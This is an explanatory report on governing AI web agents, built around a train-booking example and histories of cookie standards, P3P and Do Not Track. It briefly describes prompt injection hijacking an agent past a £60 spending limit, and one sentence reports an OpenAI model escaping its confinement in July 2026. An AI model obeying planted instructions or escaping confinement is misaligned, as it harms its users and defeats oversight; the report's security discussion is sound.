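# Who Should Set Security Rules for AI Agents on the Open Web

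## What rules web agents need and who could write them

A web agent is AI software that visits websites and acts on them for a person or an organisation. It can read pages, compare prices, fill in forms and make payments. Every major AI platform now has a browser that such an agent can drive, according to *W3C and the State of the Web in the AI Era* (Le Hegaret, 2026), a strategy paper from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops the web's technical standards. Much of what these agents visit is on the open web, where anyone with a browser can reach a site and the software's maker needs no prior contract with the site's owner. As a result, an agent's maker and a site's owner have often never dealt with each other. There are no common rules for how the agent must identify itself, what it may do or how the site can refuse it.

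### Booking a train ticket

Suppose a traveller tells an agent to book the cheapest train from Leeds to London on Friday morning, for no more than £60. The agent opens a ticket seller's site, searches, picks a train, enters the traveller's name and pays with a stored card. Six parties have a stake in that purchase.

The traveller needs the right ticket at an acceptable price, and does not want the agent to pass card details or a home address to anyone who doesn't need them. The agent's maker needs to know what the traveller agreed to and what the seller permits. It also has to guard against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text the agent will read, so that the agent follows them. The maker may be several companies. *AI Agents are not ready*, a preprint, distinguishes between the company that trained the model, the one that runs it and the developer who built the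 agent around it. The law of agency between humans starts from a simpler case, in which one agent owes undivided loyalty to one client.

The browser stores the traveller's logins and keeps each site's data separate. Its maker needs to know whether the traveller or the agent pressed "buy". The ticket seller needs to know that the order is for a real customer, and has to stop resellers' bots from buying up the cheap seats.

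A content delivery network often sits between the seller's site and its visitors. This company serves the site's pages from its own machines and filters out hostile traffic, so it has to tell a booking agent from a scraper or an attack before the page loads. *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026), from Cloudflare, one of the largest such companies, explains that this is hard because agents act for millions of people, but the server sees only an intermediary that hides them. The last party is the card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, which connects the traveller's bank to the seller's. It needs evidence that the cardholder approved this amount for this seller, because otherwise nobody knows who should bear the loss if the ticket is wrong.

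How much any of them can see depends on where the agent runs. A W3C talk, *How would AI Agents change the Web platform?* (Hazaël-Massieux, 2025), describes two arrangements. The agent can operate a browser on the traveller's own device, or it can work mostly on a server while the traveller uses the browser only to give it orders. An agent in a cloud browser can sign its requests cryptographically. An agent inside the traveller's own browser may send the seller exactly the same cookies, account details and device signals that the traveller would have sent in person. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for public services and established businesses, concludes that a valid login is evidence of control over an account but doesn't prove that a human performed the action. A good rule has to cover both arrangements, and it is much harder to cover agents in the traveller's own browser.

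### Four kinds of rule

The seller's first interest is in **terms of entry**. It might allow agents on the timetable pages, keep them off the page that reserves seats, and admit them to checkout only if they identify themselves. Sites can already publish some preferences. A robots.txt file lists the pages that crawlers should leave alone, and a newer effort called AIPREF lets publishers state how AI systems may use their content. Both are preference signals, machine-readable messages that state what a user or a site wants but do not themselves force anyone to comply. A proposal for a W3C community group (W3C, 2026) notes that these signals do not cover agents' actions, requirements to log in or identify oneself, or checks by a human.

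Sellers need a common format for their rules so that the meaning is fixed before an agent visits. A language model can read ordinary terms of service, but two agents may interpret the same paragraph differently, and the seller would struggle to show that either had broken a rule.

Web agents also need rules for **identity and delegation**. Delegation is a user's grant of limited authority to an agent, which a site can check and the user can withdraw. A seller may know that a request comes from a particular company's agent without knowing that this traveller sent it. In *The Internet Was Built For Human Agency*, Komaitis and Chowdhury (2026) write that a site would have to establish which agent is acting, on whose behalf, who authorised it, to do what, for how long and under what conditions. Current bot defences mostly look for suspicious or unusually busy traffic, and Loosemore observes that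 they cannot tell whether a legitimate customer asked the software to act.

One reason to use a shared format is that it reduces the work of connecting agents and sites. Without one, ten agent makers and ten thousand ticket sellers would need up to 100,000 private arrangements. With one, each company builds its side once, for a total of 10,010 implementations. Small sellers and new agent makers gain most, since nobody would bother to negotiate with them individually. They need an interoperable rule, written so that agents and sites made by different companies can all follow it and recognise each other's compliance.

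The traveller's £60 ceiling is one of the **limits on actions**. A hijacked agent will ignore the ceiling, so the seller or the card network must be able to read it and refuse a charge of £90. Loosemore says the new part of the problem is turning a person's instruction into limits that another organisation can check and enforce without learning more about the person than it needs. When an agent arrives with no evidence, Loosemore would have the seller use its own measures, such as a spending cap or a fresh "are you sure?" prompt. Le Hegaret's paper makes similar proposals, according to KIberblick's *W3C will Regeln für KI-Agenten im Web* (2026), a German trade-press summary.

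**Records and withdrawal of authority** both need a shared form. If the agent books the wrong Friday, the traveller will say that the instruction was clear, the agent's maker that the page was confusing, and the seller that somebody clicked "confirm". A receipt that all of them and the bank can read, showing what the traveller allowed and what the agent did, gives them evidence to settle the dispute. Withdrawal needs a shared form because if the traveller cancels the agent's permission, the cancellation has to reach every company that would otherwise go on honouring it.

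### How much agent traffic there is

Nobody has a good count. Le Hegaret gathered figures from the companies that see the most traffic, including Cloudflare, the security companies DataDome and HUMAN Security, and the Chinese security provider Ruishu Information. Le Hegaret warns that the figures are not directly comparable because each vendor measures a different slice of traffic on its own network. They also underrepresent adoption in the Asia-Pacific region.

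| Network | What the company counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | Share of traffic that no human started, 2026 | More than half |
| Cloudflare | Daily requests from AI agents, year to September 2026 | Up more than 1,700% |
| Ruishu Information | Share of traffic from AI agents, early 2025 to mid-2026 | From below 1% to 8–12% |
| DataDome | Share of all requests that came from AI, June 2026 | 1.7% |
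| HUMAN Security | Share of agent visits that landed on checkout and payment pages, June 2026 | 2.3% |

The figure in the first row makes headlines, but it is the least informative about ticket-buying agents because it covers every kind of bot, including search crawlers and the crawlers that collect text for training AI. *Content Independence Day, one year on*, by Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear of Cloudflare, announces that "agent traffic" has crossed a historic threshold but then gives the figure for all non-human traffic.

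Companies disagree about when bot traffic overtook human traffic. In *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right*, an article for the magazine Fortune, Osmonbekov (2026) reported that Cloudflare puts the date in June 2026 and the French technology group Thales puts it in 2023. Rudy Yang, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, told Osmonbekov that there is no standard way to measure bot traffic and that no provider sees the whole web. Detection systems also count only bots that identify themselves or match a known signature. They count an agent that behaves like a person in an ordinary browser as a person, so the true number of agents is probably higher than these companies report.

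In June 2026, 79% of the agent visits that HUMAN Security observed were to product and search pages. Agents browse a great deal but seldom reach checkout, and KIberblick takes this as a reason to write rules now, before a large share of orders depends on agents.

The mix of agents changes quickly. Comet, the browser made by the AI company Perplexity, produced 47.6% of the agent traffic that HUMAN Security saw in June and 40.7% in August. ChatGPT Agent's share rose from 6% in July to 19.8% in August. HUMAN Security tentatively links this rise to OpenAI's closure of its separate Atlas browser on 9 August. A seller that relied on a fixed list of approved agents would have had to revise it within weeks.

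Sites are already blocking agents without common rules. Customers on HUMAN Security's network blocked 21.3% of agent traffic in June and 17.5% in July, and the July rate was still nearly twice May's.

### Who could write the rules

Standards bodies are organisations where companies and experts agree on technical specifications. The two most relevant here are the W3C, which develops standards for the web, and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops standards for the protocols underneath it. The W3C describes itself as a community of member organisations, full-time staff and the public. People take part in the IETF as individuals rather than as corporate members, though employers pay for much of their time. Both bodies decide by consensus, which means a group must hear and weigh objections but need not satisfy everyone.

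*W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (Flanagan, 2026) found less direct duplication between the W3C and the IETF than one might expect. At the IETF, one group is writing AIPREF and another, Web Bot Auth, is working on a cryptographic way to prove which automated client is making a request. *Reflections from TPAC 2026* (de Vries, 2026) reports that broad consensus emerged at the W3C's annual meeting in October 2026 to form an Agentic Web Working Group.

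Neither body can make anyone use what it publishes. W3C documents call a browser a user agent, the older web term for any software that acts for a person on the web. *User Agents* (Yasskin and Capadisli, 2026) extends the term to AI systems that act for a user, and holds that all such software owes its user protection, honesty and loyalty. On that view, the traveller's agent must put the traveller's interests ahead of its maker's. W3C's *TAG Note explained* (2026) repeats the point for new kinds of agents. Yet *User Agents* acknowledges that makers choose which features to implement, and it is a Group Note, a type of publication that neither W3C nor its members endorse. A standards body has influence because companies want their products to work together, and because a government or a large buyer can require a standard that already exists.

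Industry foundations are non-profit organisations, funded largely by companies, that host shared specifications and code. The Linux Foundation hosts Agent2Agent, a protocol from Google that lets agents from different vendors find and communicate with one another. *AI, web, and standards* (De Vries, 2026) lists the newer Agentic AI Foundation alongside the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to outside tools and data. Foundations can move fast because the companies that write a specification also release products that use it, but they cannot force companies that don't take part to follow it.

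The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is an agency of the US Department of Commerce that writes guidelines and methods of measurement. Federal agencies must follow some of its standards, but private companies generally adopt them by choice, unless a contract or another law requires it. In practice, NIST can define careful conduct and leave others to require it.

Regulators enforce laws on privacy, consumer protection, competition or AI, and can order a company to change its software or fine it if it refuses. They have had more reason to take an interest since July 2026, when, as Osmonbekov noted, an OpenAI model escaped its confinement. But regulators have power only within their jurisdiction, and statutes are poorly suited to specifying message formats. Some goals therefore need several bodies to act together. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred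 AI, proposes a legal duty on agent providers to act in their users' best interests, and says this would take coordinated action by technical standards bodies, federal regulators and Congress.

Gatekeepers are companies whose refusal can cut others off from users or sites. Of all the candidates, they have the most immediate power over software they did not write. If a browser maker stops supporting a feature, every site that relied on it has to adapt. A card network binds banks and merchants by contract and can decide which payments it will carry. Weiss and colleagues report that more than 20% of the web sits behind Cloudflare's network, and that Cloudflare blocks AI training crawlers on new domains by default. They call enforcement at the network level far more effective than voluntary standards like robots.txt. The claim promotes the company's own product, but network enforcement has a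 clear advantage because it can stop a crawler whose operator ignores robots.txt.

### Four conditions and the question of legitimacy

The test applied here to every rule is this reference's own yardstick, and no standards body or government has adopted it. A rule works if four conditions hold:

1. The parties have agreed on a text.
2. Those who must apply the rule do so.
3. Someone can detect breaches.
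4. Breaches have a cost.

A rule might require an agent to get the traveller's confirmation before it buys a non-refundable ticket. The parties writing the rule would have to agree on whether a tap on a phone is enough and whether one tap also covers the return journey. Agent makers would then have to build the confirmation step, even though every extra tap makes their product slower than a rival's. Detecting violations is the weakest part. If the agent works inside the traveller's own browser, the seller cannot tell whether the traveller or the agent clicked "confirm", unless the confirmation carries a signature that the agent could not have produced alone. A violation could lead to a refused order, a card dispute that goes against the agent's maker, or a fine.

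Companies can start on the second condition before anyone has met the first. WebMCP, a proposed way for sites to offer agents ready-made actions, runs in a Chrome trial and in ChatGPT's built-in browser. Yet Nabors (2026) notes in *Google and OpenAI Want Your Site to Talk to Agents* that it is a community group's draft and not on the W3C's standards track. AIPREF, by contrast, does not try to enforce publishers' preferences or determine whether an AI system respected them, according to Flanagan, so even once its text is finished, someone else would have to meet the third and fourth conditions.

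A rule can meet all four conditions and still come from someone with no fair claim to decide. Legitimacy depends on who is represented, who can appeal and who answers for mistakes.

Standards bodies are more representative than gatekeepers, but less so than the word "community" implies. Only member organisations vote for the W3C's Technical Architecture Group, which published *User Agents*. For the five seats open in late 2026, W3C (2026) lists eight nominees, each nominated by at least one member. Oracle, Ant Group and Microsoft each employ one. Four are invited experts, one of them nominated by a Dutch government agency. Travellers and small ticket sellers outside the membership cannot vote, although anyone may comment on drafts.

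Mark Nottingham's essay *What's Missing in the ‘Agentic’ Story* defends this system on the grounds that browsers balance the interests of users against those of sites, standards bodies negotiate the trade-offs in the open, and a user who dislikes the result can pick another browser. Much of the defence depends on that last point, which holds for agents only if people can switch between them. Komaitis and Chowdhury worry that users may be locked into one agent because it has become their gateway to the internet.

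Public bodies and standards bodies are more likely than companies to offer a way to appeal. A W3C member can object formally and have a council hear the objection, and a company can challenge a regulator's order in court. If a content delivery network blocks an agent, the agent's maker must generally complain to the network or to the site's owner. Cloudflare is in an awkward position to hear such complaints because it sells protection to sites while, by its own account, nearly 80% of leading AI companies are also its customers.

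Responsibility for mistakes is the least settled of the three. Yang told Osmonbekov that agents cannot fully take part in the online economy until someone solves payments and liability. Komaitis and Chowdhury fear that, as actions pass through chains of agents and platforms, "attribution may survive technically while accountability disappears in practice." Rules meant to prevent losses can also cause them. If a content delivery network wrongly blocks the agent, the £60 fare may sell out before the traveller can book it. The traveller has no contract with the network, and the seller may never learn that it lost a customer.

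## Cookies: a standard browser makers ignored and a ban Google dropped

A cookie is a short piece of text that a website gives a browser to keep and return on later visits. In the 1990s, engineers at the IETF tried to make browsers refuse the cookies that let advertisers follow people from site to site, but the two largest browser makers ignored their standard. More than twenty years later, Google promised a similar block in Chrome, worked on it for over five years and then dropped the plan.

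### How a cookie follows someone

Browsers and websites exchange pages through a protocol called HTTP, which doesn't link one request to the next. With HTTP alone, a site selling train tickets couldn't tell that the person on the payment page was the one who had picked the 8:15 to London. Lou Montulli, an engineer at the browser maker Netscape, wrote the original cookie specification to solve this problem for one of the company's customers, and Netscape's Navigator supported cookies from 1994.

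The current specification, *HTTP State Management Mechanism* (Barth, 2011), gives an example in which a server sends a page along with the line `Set-Cookie: SID=31d4d96e407aad42`. SID stands for "session identifier", and only the server can interpret the string after it. With its next request, the browser sends back `Cookie: SID=31d4d96e407aad42`, and the server looks up the data it stored under that string, such as a half-finished booking. The server can attach conditions, such as an expiry date or a wider group of addresses that should receive the cookie. If it attaches none, the browser returns the cookie only to the server that set it and deletes it when the session ends.

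Tracking is possible because most pages contain parts from other companies. Suppose a newspaper's page carries an advert with an image stored at ads.example. The browser fetches the image without asking the reader, and ads.example sends a cookie with it. Here ads.example is a third party, meaning a company whose content or code loads when the user chooses to visit someone else's site.

The next day the same person opens the ticket seller's site, which also carries an advert from ads.example. The browser requests the image and sends back the cookie, normally with the address of the page it is showing. Even without the person's name, the advertising company knows that the same browser loaded a particular article on Monday and a page about trains to London on Tuesday. With adverts on thousands of sites, it can build a long record of someone's reading and shopping, and a single purchase can connect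 that record to a name and address.

### How the IETF wrote its rule

Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft, an IETF working document that lapses after six months unless somebody revises it or moves it forward. A working group discusses the draft, mostly on a public mailing list. When the chair judges that the group has reached "rough consensus", the chair issues a Last Call for remaining objections. The draft then goes to the Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), a committee of experienced engineers who supervise the working groups. The IESG holds its own Last Call across the whole IETF. If the IESG approves the text, an editor numbers it and publishes it as an RFC (Request for Comments).

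A published RFC never changes, though a later one can replace it. In the 1990s a new specification started as a Proposed Standard, and it could advance only after two independent teams had built versions that worked together.

By late 1995 the HTTP working group had three proposals for linking a browser's separate requests to a website. Brian Behlendorf wanted the browser to choose the identifier, so that the user would control it. David Kristol of Bell Labs suggested a string that the browser would return only to the server that had issued it. Montulli proposed Netscape's cookies. Kristol agreed to lead a sub-group, which grew to eight people including Montulli. They soon settled on Netscape's design because it was already in use, while any other mechanism would have meant waiting for new browsers and servers.

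In February 1996 the sub-group recognised that third-party cookies threatened privacy. Koen Holtman, a Dutch participant, had worked out in theory how a company could use them to build profiles, and he persuaded the others that Europeans in particular would object. The engineers hardly knew that advertising networks existed, as DoubleClick, one of the first, had incorporated only the month before.

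Their draft introduced the term "unverifiable transaction" for a request that the user cannot review before the browser makes it, such as an automatic request for an advert. Browsers were not to accept or send third-party cookies in such transactions. A browser maker could offer a setting that allowed these cookies if it was off by default.

Few people objected while the text was open for comment. In August 1996 one critic, Paul Grand, wrote that the default would hurt web commerce. Harald Alvestrand, then a member of the IESG, answered that he couldn't see how being unable to track people would do advertising services much harm. The IESG itself worried that the draft was too lenient. The sub-group had counted a link as "verifiable" if the user could find it by reading the page's source code, and the IESG doubted this was enough.

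The IETF published the result as RFC 2109 in February 1997. Kristol's group had essentially finished the text in seven months, and approval and publication took another seven. During those fourteen months, Microsoft's Internet Explorer became a serious rival to Navigator, and advertising networks became common, many with business models that relied on third-party cookies.

### Protest, deadlock and a second RFC

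Dwight Merriman of DoubleClick objected in March 1997 that switching third-party cookies off by default amounted to banning them, because 99% of people would see no reason to change the setting. Yaron Goland of Microsoft added that small sites that depended on advertising might close. Defenders of the rule replied that the ad networks could still show adverts and would lose only the ability to choose them by tracking readers. After 69 messages in seven days, the working group's chair, Larry Masinter, called a halt to the discussion.

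The networks also felt ambushed. They hadn't known that the IETF was writing a cookie standard, and nobody had told them, though the process had been open to anyone.

Dan Jaye proposed a compromise, the "certified cookie". An advertiser would attach a signed certificate stating what it did with the data, and independent auditors would check the statement. The browser would accept or refuse the cookie according to the user's preferences. The group liked the idea but wanted it as an addition to the basic rule.

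RFC 2109 also had a technical fault. It added new attributes to the existing `Set-Cookie` header on the assumption that browsers would ignore any they didn't recognise. Navigator did, but Internet Explorer mistook the last unfamiliar attribute for the cookie and sent that back instead. Explorer had 20–30% of the market by then, so the group had to move the new attributes to a separate header, `Set-Cookie2`. Sites and browser makers each had no reason to adopt the new header until the other did.

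By August 1997 the group was repeating the same arguments. Kristol took the privacy rules out so that it could finish the technical part, which it did by February 1998. He then put the rules back and, to his surprise, nobody commented. The draft spent most of the next two years waiting for the IESG, whose newer members wanted firmer guidance on privacy. RFC 2965 appeared in October 2000, five and a half years after the first discussion, with third-party cookies still off by default.

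### Why Netscape and Microsoft could ignore it

Netscape and Microsoft both left third-party cookies on. Kristol thought the reason was commercial, and his explanation is convincing. The companies gave their browsers away and sold server software to businesses that wanted targeted advertising. During work on the standard, a critic employed by a major vendor more or less told him that the company would never support it.

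Users applied no pressure either. The analytics company WebSideStory reported in 2001 that people had rejected fewer than 1% of cookies in over a billion page views. This is weak evidence that users were content, since most had probably never heard of cookies or had no easy way to refuse some and keep others.

RFC 2109 only roughly met the first of the four conditions. Breaches were also easy to detect, since anyone could install Navigator and look at its settings. The rule failed because browser makers didn't apply it and faced no penalty for refusing.

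Many technical standards need no outside enforcement. For example, a browser that gets HTTP wrong can't load pages, so its users leave. But a browser that ignored the cookie default still worked, and on some sites it worked better than one that followed it. The same difference will matter for web agents. If sites turn away agents that don't identify themselves in an agreed format, agent makers have a reason to adopt the format. They have no similar reason to adopt the confirmation step for non-refundable tickets, because an agent that skips it will still get the ticket.

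The work still had some effect. Netscape added a setting for refusing third-party cookies, though it accepted them by default, and RFC 2109 set off a public argument about tracking. In January 2000, a federal investigation began after it emerged that DoubleClick, then merging with the database marketer Abacus Direct, had compiled profiles of 100,000 people without their knowledge. Until then, Kristol had to tell journalists that he knew of no actual abuse.

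The record on legitimacy is mixed. The mailing list was public, but the advertising networks took no part in the drafting, and ordinary users had no representatives except engineers guessing what they would want.

### What the later cookie standards say

In 2011 Barth gave up on reforming cookies and wrote down how browsers and servers actually used them. His specification, RFC 6265, moved both earlier RFCs to "Historic" status. It endorses no policy on third-party cookies and gives browser makers "wide latitude to experiment" with them. Barth also warned that blocking third-party cookies often fails against determined companies, because two cooperating servers can pass an identifier in a link instead.

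The text meant to replace it, *Cookies* (Bingler and colleagues, 2026), goes further and recommends that browsers adopt a policy on third-party cookies "as restrictive as compatibility constraints permit". The editors think it is too early to declare consensus on a mechanism, and they treat the changes browser makers are now making as experiments that a later standard might adopt.

The IESG approved this text as a Proposed Standard on 2 December 2025. The IESG's *Protocol Action* (2025) describes broad agreement, especially among implementers, and no controversy over particular points. The editors' copy from November 2026 is still labelled "Internet-Draft". Van Kesteren and Hofmann (2026), who work for Apple and Google, are already editing a successor.

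The newer texts have not caused the same conflict because they mostly record what browser makers have already decided to do, whereas Kristol's group tried to change what browsers did.

### P3P: promises a browser could read

The W3C developed something similar to the certified cookie. In June 1996 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, held a workshop on online privacy, where participants discussed whether sites could disclose their practices automatically. W3C members took up the idea, and in May 1997, while the IETF was arguing over RFC 2109, the W3C set up the Platform for Privacy Preferences, or P3P. A site would answer standard multiple-choice questions about what data it collected, why, who received it and how long it kept it. The browser would compare the answers with the user's preferences.

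The W3C published P3P in 2002 with two formats, a detailed file called a full policy and a compact policy. A site sent the compact policy with a cookie as a string of three- and four-letter codes, such as TEL for telemarketing or FIN for financial information.

Microsoft built support for compact policies into Internet Explorer 6, 7 and 8. Microsoft had refused to block all third-party cookies, but by default these browsers rejected any that came without a compact policy, or with one stating that the cookie's owner collected personally identifiable information without offering the user a choice. This gave advertisers and other embedded services a strong reason to send a compact policy, whether or not it was true.

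*Token Attempt* (Leon, Cranor and colleagues, 2010) measured the result. Cranor had helped write P3P, so the study is not a hostile account. The researchers collected compact policies from 33,139 websites and used scripts to look for codes that weren't in the standard, missing required codes and codes that contradicted each other.

| What Leon and colleagues checked | Result |
|---|---|
| Compact policies with at least one error | 11,176 of 33,139 (34%) |
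| Errors among the 100 most visited sites | 21 of the 48 that had a compact policy |
| Errors among sites certified by the privacy-seal company TRUSTe | 134 of the 391 that had a compact policy |
| Sites that also had the full policy P3P required | 7,016 of 33,139 (21%) |
| Invalid policies that Internet Explorer accepted by default | 98% |

These are minimum figures, because a script can detect malformed policies but not false ones. Some of the errors were plainly typing mistakes, but others are hard to explain that way. Amazon's whole policy was the made-up code AMZN, and in 2009 Facebook's had been HONK. Internet Explorer checked only for combinations of codes it was set to reject and ignored any code it didn't recognise, so it accepted policies made up of nonsense codes.

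Microsoft's support site recommended one of the faulty policies, "CAO PSA OUR", to developers whose cookies Internet Explorer was blocking by mistake, and 2,756 sites in the sample sent exactly that string. A blog post on the technology publisher O'Reilly's site offered a correctly formed string that would get a cookie past any privacy setting. The researchers found it 4,360 times and checked 30 of the sites that used it by hand. Half had no privacy policy that they could find, and none of the others had one that properly matched the codes.

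Websites faced no penalty for false P3P policies. Regulators from several countries had agreed in 2002 that consumers could rely on a P3P policy as a statement, and the FTC could act against deceptive claims, but by 2010 it had brought no case over a machine-readable claim. Leon and colleagues concluded that users could not trust these policies unless regulators intervened. They also thought Internet Explorer could have helped by rejecting malformed policies, though some sites might then have sent well-formed false ones.

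No other major browser kept P3P. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, had removed its P3P code by 2007. Microsoft dropped P3P in Windows 10, and the W3C declared the standard obsolete in 2018.

P3P shows the risk of admitting web agents based on what they declare about themselves. If a ticket seller lets in every agent that states "I am acting for a real customer", resellers' bots will state it too. A cryptographic signature would show who made the statement, so the seller would know whom to hold responsible, but the statement could still be false.

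### Browser makers act alone

Browser makers eventually began restricting third-party cookies on their own. Some browsers block them completely, while others keep a separate set for each site the user visits, so ads.example receives one cookie on the newspaper's pages and an unrelated one on the ticket seller's. Cookiebot, which sells cookie-consent software, lists Safari and Firefox as blocking third-party cookies by default in 2026 and Chrome as allowing them.

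Google had meant to follow. In August 2019 it announced the Privacy Sandbox, a set of replacements for third-party cookies that would let advertisers keep targeting and measuring adverts. The first proposal for targeting, FLoC, had the browser sort people into groups with similar browsing habits and show each site the group's number. Mozilla refused to implement it, Apple took a negative position, and campaigners warned that it would worsen discrimination and predatory targeting (Fortune, 2024). Google replaced it with Topics, in which Chrome worked out a user's interests from recent browsing on their own device and passed a few general categories to advertisers.

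The date for removing the old cookies kept moving.

| When Google spoke | What it planned for third-party cookies in Chrome |
|---|---|
| January 2020 | Remove them by 2022 |
| 2021 | Remove them in 2023 |
| Mid-2022 | Remove them in the second half of 2024 |
| April 2024 | Begin removing them in early 2025, if the UK regulator agreed |
| July 2024 | Keep them and ask users to choose |
| April 2025 | Keep them, with no new prompt |

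The regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), said in January 2021 that it would investigate. Google sells advertising and makes the most widely used browser, and the CMA wanted to know how the plan would affect publishers and rival advertising companies. In February 2022 the CMA accepted legally binding commitments from Google to run quantitative tests of the new tools and of how removing cookies would affect advertisers. Google also had to report to the CMA every quarter, and the CMA oversaw the design. The CMA closed its case without ruling on whether Google had broken competition law, so Fortune overstated the outcome when it wrote that the CMA had decided the plans were anticompetitive.

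On 22 April 2025 Google announced that Chrome would keep its existing cookie settings. Google explained that publishers, developers, regulators and the advertising industry still had "divergent perspectives", according to the law firm Hunton's summary, *Google Announces Next Steps for Privacy Sandbox and Tracking Protections in Chrome*. It also cited newer privacy technologies and AI-based security features.

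Once Google dropped the ban, the tools it had designed to replace cookies had little purpose. On 17 October 2025 Anthony Chavez, the Google vice-president in charge of them, announced changes in *Update on Plans for Privacy Sandbox Technologies*. PPC Land's *Chrome kills most Privacy Sandbox technologies after adoption fails* lists ten that Google decided to retire, including Topics, and quotes Chavez on their "low levels of adoption". The ten also included IP Protection, which hides a user's network address from third parties. According to MarTech's *Google's Privacy Sandbox*, Chavez had promised that April to launch it within months in Incognito, Chrome's private browsing mode. The CMA released Google from its commitments the same year.

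Chrome therefore still accepts third-party cookies by default, except in Incognito windows. Google kept two of the new tools, CHIPS and FedCM, because sites had widely adopted them, according to AdExchanger's *Google Pulls The Plug On Topics, PAAPI And Other Major Privacy Sandbox*. CHIPS gives an embedded service a separate cookie on each site, and FedCM lets people sign in to one site with an account from another. Google also supports W3C work on a common way to measure, without tracking people across sites, whether an advert led to a sale.

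### Privacy against competition

The case for a ban starts with the harms of tracking. *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2014), a doctoral thesis in law, names three. Those who suspect they are being watched may avoid looking up an illness or reading about a political topic. People know little about what companies do with their data and have little control over it. And a company that knows a person's habits can exclude that person from an offer or exploit a weakness. Zuiderveen Borgesius concedes that advertising pays for many free services and that many people prefer targeted adverts to random ones.

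He argues that asking each person for permission is a poor substitute for a ban because many people click "I agree" to anything, a problem that also affects Europe's consent banners. If so, the default setting decides the matter for most people, as Merriman said in 1997 when he was arguing for the other side.

A ban would remove the easiest way for a company to follow users around the web when they never chose to visit its site. It would not end tracking, because a large site can still profile its own visitors, and some companies already recognise browsers by their technical characteristics, a practice called fingerprinting.

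The competition objection to the ban is that Google would have lost less than its rivals. An advertising company with no popular website of its own depends on third-party cookies to learn what people do online. Google runs a search engine, a video service and hundreds of millions of accounts, so it could still have collected a great deal of data without those cookies. Its rivals would have had to use replacement tools that Google designed and that ran inside Google's browser. A group of US state attorneys general made this argument in an antitrust complaint that they amended in March 2021, claiming that advertisers would in effect have to use Google as a middleman.

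The privacy and competition arguments are both sound. The first is about whether strangers should be able to follow people by default, while the second is about who should end the practice and on what terms, and gives no reason to keep the tracking itself. Safari and Firefox had shown that a browser could block these cookies and remain usable, and neither Apple nor Mozilla has an advertising business on Google's scale to protect. The better answer to the competition concern was to remove the cookies under supervision, with limits on what Google could do with its own data. The CMA's commitments were an attempt at that supervision.

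It is unclear why the attempt failed. AdExchanger blames years of delay, weak interest from the industry and changing demands from regulators. Google's advertising customers also had reasons to want to keep the cookies. The delays were partly responsible for the low adoption that Chavez cited, since advertisers had little reason to pay for new tools while the old cookies still worked. `Set-Cookie2` had faced the same problem in 1997.

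The conflict could return with web agents, because Google makes both Chrome and AI agents that compete with other companies' agents. Suppose Google made Chrome block outside agents from filling in payment forms, citing the danger of prompt injection. This might be a sensible security rule, and Google could impose it with one software update. Rival agent makers would have good reason to ask whether Google's own agent had passed the same tests, and a regulator would need access to the results to find out. The CMA obtained that kind of access over cookies, but only after a year of investigation and negotiation, so a regulator that wants it for agents should ask before the browser maker changes its software.

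## Do Not Track: why eight years of negotiation produced no working rule

Do Not Track relied on companies' cooperation, unlike cookie blocking, which makes tracking harder whether or not the tracking company agrees. When a person ticked a box in the browser, the browser added a short request to everything it sent, and each company that received the request decided how to respond. From 2011, a W3C working group tried to settle what those companies should do. It closed on 17 January 2019 with two finished documents that too few companies had adopted.

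### What the browser asked and what a site could answer

A browser sends the Do Not Track request as one line of text when it asks for a page. The line is `DNT: 1` if the user prefers not to be tracked and `DNT: 0` if the user allows tracking, and the browser sends neither if the user has expressed no preference. *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)* (Fielding and Singer, 2019) defines this signal and requires browsers to start with no preference set, because the signal should reflect "a deliberate choice by the user". It makes an exception for browsers with names like SuperDoNotTrack, since installing one is itself a choice.

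When a reader opens the newspaper's page, the browser sends `DNT: 1` to every server that supplies part of it, including the newspaper's own and ads.example, which supplies the advert. Each server can reply with a single letter, which it sends with the content or keeps in a file at a fixed address that the browser can check beforehand.

| Reply | What the company claims |
|---|---|
| N | It does not use the data for tracking |
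| T | It may track, perhaps only for accepted purposes |
| C | It has the user's consent, which overrides the signal |
| P | It will check for consent later, and without it will delete or permanently anonymise the data within 48 hours |
| D | It is unable or unwilling to respect the signal |

Four more codes cover technical cases, such as a site that is still testing its replies.

The design also let sites negotiate exceptions with readers. Suppose the newspaper asks a reader to let ads.example track visits to the newspaper's pages, and the reader agrees. The newspaper's page tells the browser to store an exception, and the browser then sends `DNT: 0` to ads.example on the newspaper's site while still sending it `DNT: 1` elsewhere. The newspaper could also refuse to show the page until the reader agreed.

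Fielding and Singer left the rules for how a company must behave after receiving `DNT: 1` to a second document, *Tracking Compliance and Scope* by Doty, West and colleagues (2019). Those rules depend on whom the user meant to deal with. When a reader visits a newspaper's site, the newspaper is the first party. It may keep collecting data about its readers and choosing adverts for them, but it must not pass the data to third parties that could not have collected it themselves. A company can change roles within one page. Mozilla (2012) gave the example of a Facebook "Like" button on a Mozilla page. Facebook is a third party there until the visitor clicks the button, and then it becomes a first party too.

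A third party that receives `DNT: 1` must not connect what someone does on one site with what they do on another. It may still keep the data it needs for security, fixing faults, billing and auditing, and limiting how often a person sees the same advert. It may also keep permanently anonymised data, or track a person who has explicitly consented.

The signal and the duties were in separate documents, so browser makers could ship the signal before anyone had agreed on the duties. PPC Land's *Explaining DNT* dates support in Internet Explorer and Firefox to March 2011, and users were already turning the signal on when the working group first met six months later.

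### How the W3C came to negotiate it

In 2007 ten consumer groups asked the FTC to set up a Do Not Track list, modelled on the American register of people who don't want sales calls. Advertisers would have had to submit the names of their tracking servers, and users could have downloaded the list to limit tracking. *The Promise and Shortcomings of Privacy Multistakeholder Policymaking* (Tene and Hughes, 2014) traces how the idea changed from a government list into a browser signal. The proposal attracted little interest until July 2010, when the FTC's chairman, Jon Leibowitz, departed from his prepared testimony to the Senate and called for an industry-led version. FTC staff endorsed the idea in a report that December, and the major browser makers began to take it seriously. The Interactive Advertising Bureau (IAB), a trade association, objected that a government mandate would amount to a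 state-sponsored ad-blocking programme.

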